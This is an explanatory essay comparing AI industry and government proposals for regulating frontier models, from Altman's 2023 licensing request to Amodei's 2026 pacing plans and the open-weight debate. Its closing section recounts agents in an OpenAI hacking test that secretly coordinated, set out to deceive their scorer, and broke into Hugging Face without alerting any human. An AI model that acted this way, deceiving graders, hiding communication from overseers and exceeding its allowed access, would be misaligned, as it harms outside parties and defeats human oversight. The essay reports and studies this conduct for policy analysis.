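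Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the signatories had not thought through what they were asking for. He argued that without coordination between countries, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, but that coordination would require a global body with alarming powers. He also doubted that researchers could show that a system was safe if the law stopped them from working on it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that campaigners had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are much easier to put into practice. He had a point, since judging before or during training whether an AI system will outperform all humans is harder than spotting a child in a factory.

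Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed the extinction statement in 2023, did not sign this one, and neither did Zuckerberg or any other head of a leading lab. The Future of Life Institute reported that some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did sign, as did Mostaque, who had now signed all three texts. Several of the leading companies openly aimed to build superintelligence, so by signing, their heads would have been asking governments to forbid their own goal. Musk, who had signed the institute's pause letter in 2023 but by now had a frontier lab of his own, did not sign this statement.

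## Which rules have AI companies proposed since 2023?

The extinction statement of May 2023 did not commit its signatories to any rule, but several of the companies whose leaders signed it were making detailed proposals elsewhere. Most date from two short periods, May to July 2023 and June to November 2026. They can be compared on four questions that Musk left almost entirely open in 2017: which models a rule would cover, what a developer would have to show, who would check, and what would happen to a developer that failed.

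### Altman's licence and IBM's objection

Altman made the best-known request on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of a US Senate subcommittee on technology and the law. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, testified beside him (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The senators were receptive. IAPP's *US Senate hearing showcases consensus for AI guardrails* quotes the chair, Richard Blumenthal, as saying that Congress had failed on social media and must act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". In 2017, Musk had given the governors a similar reason to act early.

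Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses which rules they would make. Altman gave three:

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". PBS's *Watch live* (2023) reports that the agency, which could be American or global, would also be able to take the licence away.
2. The agency would set safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before release.
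3. Independent experts, employed by neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

This was far more than Altman had offered in his 2015 blog post, which mentioned only "a certain checkpoint", but he still did not say exactly where the checkpoint should be. He told the senators that computing power would be the easiest trigger to use, but that he would prefer to define it by what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Nobody knows what a model can do until somebody has trained it. The agency could therefore use a model's abilities to decide whether a company may release it, but would have to base a permit to start training on something it can measure beforehand, such as computing power.

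Altman's prepared testimony was milder than his answer to Kennedy. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he suggested that companies test models internally and externally before release and publish the results, and that the government consider a combination of "licensing or registration". Registration is very different from licensing, because the government would only learn that a model exists. Altman also said that the United States should regulate first, but that "to be effective we do need something global", according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*.

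Montgomery disagreed with him about the agency. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency for AI, she said she did not think so, and that the government should build on what it already had. She asked Congress for a "precision regulation approach", IBM's position since 2020, under which the law would govern particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

Under IBM's approach, a developer has little to prove until somebody uses a model for something risky, such as screening job applicants. An existing regulator that knows the field then checks that use. This is a sensible way to deal with biased hiring software, which Altman's tests would have done little about. A specialist in employment law will probably handle that problem better than a new AI agency. But IBM's rules did not cover Altman's example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's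 computers, which could happen before any customer had used it.

### An atomic agency for superintelligence

On 22 May 2023, six days after the hearing, Altman and fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a short post called *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for such systems.

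The founders proposed that an international authority oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, limit deployment and set security requirements. Companies could start by following some of the future rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them. Models below the threshold, including open-source ones, would not need licences or audits.

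The IAEA's inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons, but the agency cannot shut down a reactor or punish a government. If it finds a violation, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action. OpenAI's proposed authority, though modelled on the IAEA, would have had greater powers, because it could itself restrict deployment. The post did not explain why the United States or China would accept such an authority over its own companies.

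The nuclear comparison works better for inspection. Nuclear inspectors can count fuel rods and weigh uranium, and the founders suggested that an AI authority could track computing power and energy use. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. But inspectors who find a large data centre still do not know whether the model inside is dangerous, so the authority would also need good tests of the models themselves.

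The post also included a less noticed suggestion that leading developers could agree, with the new authority's backing, to limit how fast frontier AI capability grows each year. This limit would be neither a licence nor a pause. Amodei made a related proposal in 2026.

### Microsoft's licences and Google's objection to a "Department of AI"

Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* on 25 May 2023. Its president, Brad Smith, had asked in 2018 for regulation of a single use of AI, facial recognition. He now wanted rules for three layers of the industry: applications, the models behind them, and the data centres where the models run.

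Most of the new proposals concerned the most capable AI models. A developer of a "highly capable" model would need a licence, preferably from a new agency. It would have to notify the government before a large training run, assess the risks, and have both its own staff and outside experts test the model before release. Operators of the largest data centres would also need licences and would have to know which customers were using their machines to build such models, much as banks have to know whose money they hold. An operator could then notice if a customer tried to train a model in secret.

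Microsoft also asked for "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as electricity grids or water supplies. Operators would have to be able to slow or stop these systems, and would have to test the brakes regularly. Microsoft compared these to the emergency brakes that the law requires on lifts and trains. This is a use-based rule like those IBM favoured, so Microsoft combined both approaches.

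In June 2023, Google told the US Commerce Department that it preferred a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement to a new "Department of AI". The hub would be a technical body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards but does not police companies. The spokes would be the regulators that already oversee banks, hospitals and other industries, and they would enforce the rules with NIST's advice.

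Google had a good point about expertise, because a medical regulator understands patients and hospitals. But a general-purpose model belongs to no single industry. Google's plan, like IBM's, leaves unclear which industry regulator would be responsible for stopping the release of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

### Rules that depend on tests that did not exist

In the summer of 2023, Amodei and a large group of researchers each made outside testing central to their proposals. Both admitted that nobody yet knew how to do it well.

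Amodei testified to the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). He warned that within two or three years AI might be able to supply the steps most people are missing to carry out a large biological attack. He recommended that the government secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to finished models, to keep the technology from rivals. He also wanted a rule that new models must pass tough safety tests before release, with outside parties and government security experts among the testers.

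His third recommendation was public funding for research into how to test AI. He told the senators that AI testing was at an early stage compared with the testing of cars or aeroplanes, and that a testing law might not work without better measurements. A company could pass every test the law required and still release a dangerous model because the tests had measured the wrong things.

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) had made a more systematic case earlier that month in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Some of the co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, while most of the others came from universities and research institutes. The paper explains why frontier models need their own rules:

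- A dangerous ability can appear unexpectedly, even late in development.
- Once a model is in use, it is hard to stop people misusing it.
- A model's abilities spread quickly, because others steal it, copy it or build their own.

Regulating only how AI is used does not work well under these conditions, because a model's abilities may spread before anyone enforces the rule.

The group proposed processes for setting safety standards, a duty to register and report to regulators, and some means of enforcement, such as a supervisory authority or a licensing system. Developers would assess a model's risks before deployment, let outsiders examine the model, use the results to decide whether to deploy it, and monitor it afterwards. The group also discussed the danger of regulatory capture.

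Unlike most of the other proposals, it gave a number for the trigger. It suggested, as a simple first approach, that a rule could cover any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). OpenAI has not disclosed the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵, one fifth of that threshold. The rule would therefore have covered no model known at the time, and would have started to apply as companies trained larger ones. A rule of this kind could have answered Krzanich's 2017 question about what there was to regulate. However, developers learn to get more out of the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold gradually lets through more dangerous models.

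### Amodei's aviation agency

Amodei returned to the subject on 10 June 2026 with a long essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and a legislative proposal from Anthropic. Earlier that year the company had restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Amodei took Mythos as proof that AI models were now strategically important tools, and he thought biological risks might soon follow.

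He explained that Anthropic had asked for less in the meantime because the form of the risks was unclear in 2023 and 2024, so a law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He cited the Collingridge dilemma. Anthropic therefore concentrated on transparency, reasoning that disclosure would produce the evidence for better laws later. This does not fit well with his Senate testimony of July 2023, when he asked for mandatory tests. The two accounts are consistent if he wanted tests from the start and settled for transparency because it seemed achievable, and he does write that such measures "felt like all that was possible".

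The 2026 plan covers models above a compute threshold. A qualified outside body would test each of them for four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research and development that could speed up the other three

If the outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. The tester could be a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

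This differs from the licence that Altman requested in 2023 in what happens when the agency is slow. Under a licensing system, a developer cannot proceed until the agency agrees, so a slow or understaffed agency delays products. If the government only has the power to block, a developer that has completed the mandatory tests can presumably go ahead unless officials act, which means products get through when the agency is slow. This would matter a great deal if a new agency had trouble hiring people who understand frontier models.

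The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that under Anthropic's legislative framework, developers would publish a safety framework, issue risk reports at least twice a year and tell the agency about any serious security incident within 15 days. Within six months of the rules taking effect, they would also have to engage at least one outside evaluator in which they had no financial interest. Civil penalties would depend on a company's global annual revenue and increase with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

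The framework also addresses "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient tester. A similar problem was serious before the financial crisis of 2008, when banks that sold risky mortgage investments chose and paid the credit rating agencies that rated them. Anthropic would have somebody rate the evaluators and assign them to companies, so that companies could not choose their own. But evaluators may still depend on fees from a few large developers, which would give them a reason to keep all of those developers content.

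Amodei thought that even these measures might soon be too weak, and wrote that governments might need more aggressive rules if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes. But he did not want to "get ahead of ourselves", and preferred to design rules for the dangers already emerging. The plan therefore treats AI mainly as a threat to public safety that could kill large numbers of people, and postpones rules for a threat to humanity as a whole. Musk had asked for a regulator in 2017 because he thought society could not postpone such rules.

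### Three plans in five weeks

By mid-July 2026 Hassabis and Altman had also published plans. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that the three agreed on a lot. All wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single body to set standards, certify that companies met them and restrict access to models that were too dangerous. They also wanted the United States to lead, cited as reasons near-term security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and targeted only the few most powerful models.

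The heads of the same laboratories had agreed on a one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023, and three years later they agreed on the outline of an institution. Google had told the government in 2023 that it did not want a "Department of AI", but the head of its own laboratory now favoured a single body for frontier models.

They disagreed about how much power the federal government should have. Amodei went furthest, proposing a federal agency that could block a model's release. OpenAI's framework relied on strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests models. CAISI would become the government's main evaluator of frontier models and would measure how much AI was speeding up its own development. All three men accepted that somebody should be able to restrict a dangerous model, and they disagreed mostly about who that should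 be. A private or semi-private body may find it easier to hire experts and keep up with the technology, but it may also find it harder to refuse the companies whose experts it needs.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's framework reads like a list of duties but is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For example, the framework's proposed transparency reports are supposed to be comparable between companies, which is possible only after somebody has decided what every company must measure and how. A law that imposed all the duties on the same day would require companies to meet standards that did not exist yet. Amodei described a version of this problem to the Senate in 2023.

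### From testing releases to slowing development

The plans of June and July mainly concerned the release of finished models, but Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for slowing development itself. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July, during a test of their hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He offered little to support the dates in this forecast.

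He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. These embedded evaluators check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this needs government support because it is "legally challenging". Competition law, for instance, generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.
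3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Embedded evaluators work in a company's building and read the same documents as its staff, so they have a good chance of knowing what the company is training. The pause letter of March 2023 gave outsiders no way to learn this. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

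He also argued that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. He compared studying misbehavior in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about research on misbehaving models, but it overlooks other uses of the time, such as six months of work on testing methods. Amodei himself told the Senate in July 2023 that the science of testing was in its infancy and needed money.

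Altman responded favourably. According to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean an end to innovation. Later that month he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, and the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

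On 30 November Amodei turned the idea into an outline for a federal law. He names the five principles in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises what they would mean for companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
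2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties carry out mandatory tests, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires what Anthropic had already accepted voluntarily.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company has to wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
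5. **Pacing.** A company may not train or deploy a model beyond certain thresholds of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The biggest change since June is when the rules apply. Testing a model before release is too late if the model escapes control during training, and it does not address self-improvement, which happens entirely inside the company.

### What a waiting period would do

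Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg*. Even a short wait could matter if each AI model speeds up work on the next. For example, if a company hypothetically needs 180 days to build its next model with the help of the current one, and each new model halves the time needed for its successor, the intervals are 180, 90, 45 days and so on. Ten generations then take just under 360 days in total, with the tenth taking about eight hours.

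If the company has to wait 60 days before it can use each new model in this way, the ten generations take about 960 days. Even when the research takes only hours, at least 60 days pass between generations, so people have time to examine each model before it helps design another. With a 14-day wait, which Anthropic adopted for itself as an experiment, the ten generations take about 500 days.

The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep using its older models during the wait. A waiting period also limits how often new generations come, but not how much more capable each one is. If one generation were enormously more capable than the last, the law would guarantee only that the company examined it for two or three months before building on it. The fifth principle is meant to address this, but depends on good thresholds.

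Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Yet a government allowed to stop a company from training a model until its safeguards catch up could impose a pause on that company. Unlike the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, this one would depend on a test result instead of a date, and a company with good safeguards might never face one.

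Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next models from November to January to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). No incident had caused the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that reasoning, no company could be expected to accept a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days while its rivals carried on, which is why he asked for a law.

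Amodei's plan would also make federal rules mostly a minimum, so that states can be stricter, and keep companies liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but considers Anthropic's own standard of safety "woefully inadequate". He disputes the plan's premise that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If that premise is wrong, a company could pass every audit and still lose control of its system.

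### OpenAI's limits without numbers

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and gave this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people.

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes two proposed principles. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before they pass each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

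OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to the word that actually comes next. If the probabilities for *N* words are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, with *n* = *N*, the perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

If a model gives the two words of a passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that no company could go below without proving its safeguards.

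Perplexity is useful for this purpose because it is a single number that tends to fall steadily as models improve and, unlike exam scores, does not reach a ceiling. But to compare companies, an inspector would need to test every model on the same passages, none of which could have been in the training data. The larger problem is that perplexity measures text prediction rather than behaviour. Developers can teach a model to use tools, write long programs or work in a team of agents, all of which may make it more dangerous without making it better at predicting text.

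OpenAI seems to have allowed for this to some extent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold lies, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Downes called the statement a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because having to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before each step would restrain companies if an outsider judged the proof. Without an outsider, each company decides for itself.

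OpenAI's May 2023 *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an international authority with the power to inspect and restrict. The new statement is more specific about how to measure capability but less specific about who would act on the measurement, though OpenAI's summer framework had given the evaluator's role to CAISI.

Also on 30 November, Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Almost nobody disagrees with that principle, and the Asilomar principles of 2017 already included a similar one. To bind companies, a pact would need inspectors and penalties.

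### The requests compared

The table places the main requests from the three years on the scale from fact-finding to a pause. Musk appears under several headings for 2017 because he described the regulator he proposed in different ways during the same session.

| Request | 2017 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding | Musk: an agency that first gains "insight" | Amodei: public money for the science of testing | OpenAI: a stronger CAISI that measures AI's role in its own development |
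| Disclosure | Nothing specific from Musk | Altman: publish test results; Anderljung and colleagues: register and report to regulators | Anthropic: risk reports at least every six months, security incidents within 15 days |
| Outside testing | Nothing specific from Musk | Altman: independent audits; Amodei: tests before release | Hassabis, Altman and Amodei: independent tests before release; Amodei: embedded evaluators |
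| Licensing | Musk: companies go ahead once regulators are convinced | Altman and Microsoft: licences for the most capable models | Amodei: power to block releases (June) and training (November) |
| Pause or slowdown | Musk: a regulator that slows down every company | Musk, through the March letter: six months above GPT-4; OpenAI: a possible yearly limit on growth | Amodei: a wait of 60 to 90 days and thresholds for training; OpenAI: shared limits, with no figure |

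Proposals for disclosure and outside testing became much more specific. In 2017 Musk did not say what companies would have to tell the agency he proposed, whereas Anthropic's 2026 framework sets deadlines in days and penalties in proportion to revenue. The focus also shifted from a model's release to its training and internal use. The proposals therefore address more directly the danger of losing control of a system, which Musk and Altman had warned about all along.

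The standard for passing has hardly become clearer. Amodei would let the government block a model that presents "unacceptable risks", and OpenAI wants "sufficient safeguards", but neither phrase specifies which test result is good enough. In 2023, Altman mentioned fixed percentages on particular tests but gave no figures. Lawmakers could let an agency set the figures, as they do with aircraft, but an AI agency would have to set its first pass marks without a long record of accidents.

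Proposals for international enforcement have become less specific since 2023, when OpenAI proposed an authority that could inspect developers anywhere. Amodei's third step is to try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states, and Hassabis's pact is so far only a principle. A national law could restrain every American company at once without slowing developers in other countries, whereas Musk wanted a regulator that could slow down all the teams developing AI.

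## Who in the industry opposed regulation in 2023, and why?

The calls for licensing met opposition within weeks. The best-known opponents were LeCun at Meta; Andrew Ng, who had co-founded the research team Google Brain and now ran a fund for AI start-ups; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; and developers of open-weight models. Some of them argued, as Krzanich and Brooks had in 2017, that it was too early to regulate AI. But Musk had never proposed a definite rule, and Altman and Microsoft now had. Much of the new opposition came from concern that licensing would leave a few companies in control of AI and perhaps stop developers from publishing their models at all.

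### Products, not research

LeCun thought language models had little understanding of the physical world, poor memory and no real ability to plan, and so lacked most of what a dangerous autonomous system would need. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that the debate about existential risk was premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat.

In an online discussion with Ng on 7 April 2023, shortly after the pause letter, he said that he supported regulating products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research and development. Under such a rule, a company might need approval to sell a medical chatbot but would not need permission to train the model behind it.

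Like Etzioni's rules for uses, product rules come too late if the harm starts inside the laboratory. LeCun could reply that a system less capable than a cat will not cause harm there. His legal proposal would then depend on his technical judgement, because product rules are enough only while models are too weak to cause serious harm from inside the laboratory.

LeCun's description of the models of 2023 was largely right, as even Amodei later agreed. But LeCun did not say how long it would remain accurate, or whether a government that waited could prepare in time.

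### Andreessen's essay

Andreessen co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which backs many AI start-ups. He published his essay on 6 June 2023, one week after the statement on extinction, and explained on a podcast that a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote*).

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argued that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He wrote that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

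Andreessen's argument that AI is not alive resembles LeCun's 2017 argument about the desire to dominate, but it goes further and is weaker. A chess program is not alive, yet it finds ways around an opponent's attempts to stop it winning. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from another venture capital firm, Point Nine, nominated Andreessen's sentence about goals for a prize for packing in the most "questionable assumptions and illogical conclusions". The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen had promised every child an AI tutor with infinite patience and compassion earlier in the same essay. Andreessen treated AI as mere code only when he discussed its dangers.

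Andreessen's argument was stronger when he asked what would count as evidence. He asked what the testable hypothesis was and how anyone would know that they were getting into a danger zone. People who want governments to act on an unprecedented danger should answer those questions. Altman gave part of an answer when he proposed testing whether a model can copy itself.

Andreessen accepted one common fear, that AI would help bad people do bad things. He proposed that governments enforce existing laws against hacking, theft and terrorism, and that defenders use AI themselves, for instance to protect computer networks or detect biological attacks. He thought controlling the technology was hopeless because, unlike plutonium, AI is "the easiest material in the world to come by", and suppressing it would take a world government that monitored every computer.

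That is true of a model that people have already downloaded, but much less true of the next frontier model, whose developer needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Relying on criminal law also leaves a gap, since the threat of prison does little to deter someone willing to die in an attack with a biological weapon.

In the most quoted part of the essay, Andreessen described the motives of people calling for AI regulation. He borrowed a story from the economics of alcohol prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned for the ban and bootleggers got rich from it. He compared people who sincerely fear AI to the Baptists, and company heads who want a government-protected cartel to the bootleggers. He admitted that their arguments still had to be considered on their merits. His own firm stood to gain if start-ups stayed unregulated.

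### Who would be left in control?

Ng told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were therefore spreading fear that AI could cause human extinction. He thought burdensome licensing would crush innovation without making AI safer.

Licensing threatens open-weight developers in particular. Altman wanted an agency that could take a licence away. A company that runs its model on its own computers can obey such an order by switching the model off, but a company that has published its model cannot, because thousands of people already have copies. For its power to withdraw licences to be effective, the agency would have to refuse most open releases in advance, so a licensing law could work as a ban on open-weight models without containing one. Duties to watch for misuse or to block dangerous customers raise the same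 problem.

OpenAI had promised to spare models below a high threshold, and some arithmetic shows how much comfort this offered. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used in training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, which it published in July 2023, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens:

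6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

That is less than one hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold that researchers suggested the same month. No start-up needed to worry about such a rule for its own models, and Meta didn't need to yet. But a year later, Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model, about 45 times as many and more than a third of the threshold. Start-ups that built products on Meta's free models also had reason to care, because a rule binding only Meta could still cut off their access to those models.

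At the end of October 2023, just before a British summit on AI safety, the open-source camp published its own short letter. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* eventually had 1,821 signatories, including LeCun, Ng, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the chief executive of the French start-up Mistral, the head of the research group EleutherAI, and an a16z partner. Joy Buolamwini, who had exposed racial bias in facial recognition, also signed, as did the French and Taiwanese ministers for digital affairs.

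Mozilla's "Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness" conceded that open models carry risks, but argued that closed ones do too. It called the belief that only "tight and proprietary control" can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power in ways that hurt competition.

The letter was much milder than Andreessen's demand for "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". The signatories wanted independent research, easier entry for new companies and better tools for regulators to monitor large AI systems. They acknowledged different views on how developers should manage and release open models. Like the extinction statement five months earlier, the letter was easy to sign because it left the difficult question open, which here was whether large open releases should need safety tests.

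Hardly anyone had made this argument in 2017, when few people imagined that a handful of companies might control a general-purpose technology. The success of ChatGPT made that possibility easy to picture.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The signatories argued that access and scrutiny make technology safer, and ordinary software offers some support for this. When thousands of programmers can read the code, one of them may spot a flaw, which the maintainers can then fix. Outside researchers can likewise study an open-weight model without its developer's permission, which matters if the developer does not want it examined.

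Correcting a model is harder than correcting ordinary software. Someone who keeps using old software with a security hole mostly endangers their own computer, so they have a reason to update it, but someone who wants to misuse a model has a reason to keep the old version. Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported in October 2023 that it had undone the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200.

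Publishing a model's weights therefore can't be undone, which counts against it under Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. But closed models can leak too. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. Keeping weights secret delays the spread of a model's capabilities, and the length of the delay depends on how well the company guards the weights and how quickly others catch up.

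Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, returned to the subject the following March, when the US Commerce Department asked for comments on open models. They urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over whether and how to regulate the publication of these models, and Mozilla promised to challenge claims about "unknown unknown" security risks. Mozilla again put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions, seeing little reason to give up known benefits because of dangers nobody could name. A defender of restrictions would say that unknown dangers should count precisely because a release can't be reversed.

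Whether the release of model weights should be restricted depends on what the model can do. Llama 2 could do little for a terrorist that a search engine could not, and a rule against publishing it would have greatly hindered researchers and small companies. The case for restriction becomes strong only when a model could help cause a catastrophe that defenders cannot yet stop. Meta, the biggest advocate of open weights in 2023, later became more guarded. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it open sourced.

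### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The claim that it was too early to regulate AI faced its strongest test so far in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that unidentified autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the agents were its own, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks could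 not be solved this way, which the test's designers had not intended.

The attack developed over several days:

1. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create directories in a shared store of software packages, and that other agents could see their names. It used a directory name to ask for help. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, eventually used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.
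2. Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate any flag without hacking anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating, so they set out to deceive it.
3. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the open internet. The next day it uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's server reveal private data, and another agent gained the ability to run its own programs there.
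4. About 700 agents joined the attack. Most of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on the 13th.

The agents mostly did not need the answers, though early reports described the attack as an attempt to steal them. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in learning about or reaching the scorer, and for about 60 this was the main motive. OpenAI had never switched on the check they feared, so they could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

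METR relied on AI agents to read most of the records and could not verify every classification, so the percentages are rough. OpenAI could also remove confidential details before publication, though the investigators said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

The agents did several things that LeCun's 2023 account of language models made seem unlikely. They pursued a plan for days, divided the work, and handed over notes when one was running out of budget. Some accepted that they would almost certainly fail their own task in order to gain information for the others. Many recognised that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None of the agents tried to alert a human.

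Tech Newsday's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun calls Elon Musk’s xAI a ‘failure’* quotes LeCun as saying, a month before the incident, that there would be no "generalized reliable agentic systems" until AI was based on world models, which learn how cause and effect work in the real world. The incident doesn't contradict his literal claim, because nobody would call these agents reliable. Customers want reliable agents, but an agent doesn't need to be reliable to break into another company's computers.

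At least on this evidence, LeCun was also right that a desire to dominate people would not arise by itself. The agents started the attack to get a passing score, much as the trading program Musk imagined started a war to raise the value of its shares.

The incident is especially hard for product rules to address, because about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. A law that applied only from the point of release would not have covered it. Criminal law, which Andreessen relies on, does not fit the incident easily either. Hacking is a crime, but hacking laws are mainly aimed at people who break in deliberately, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

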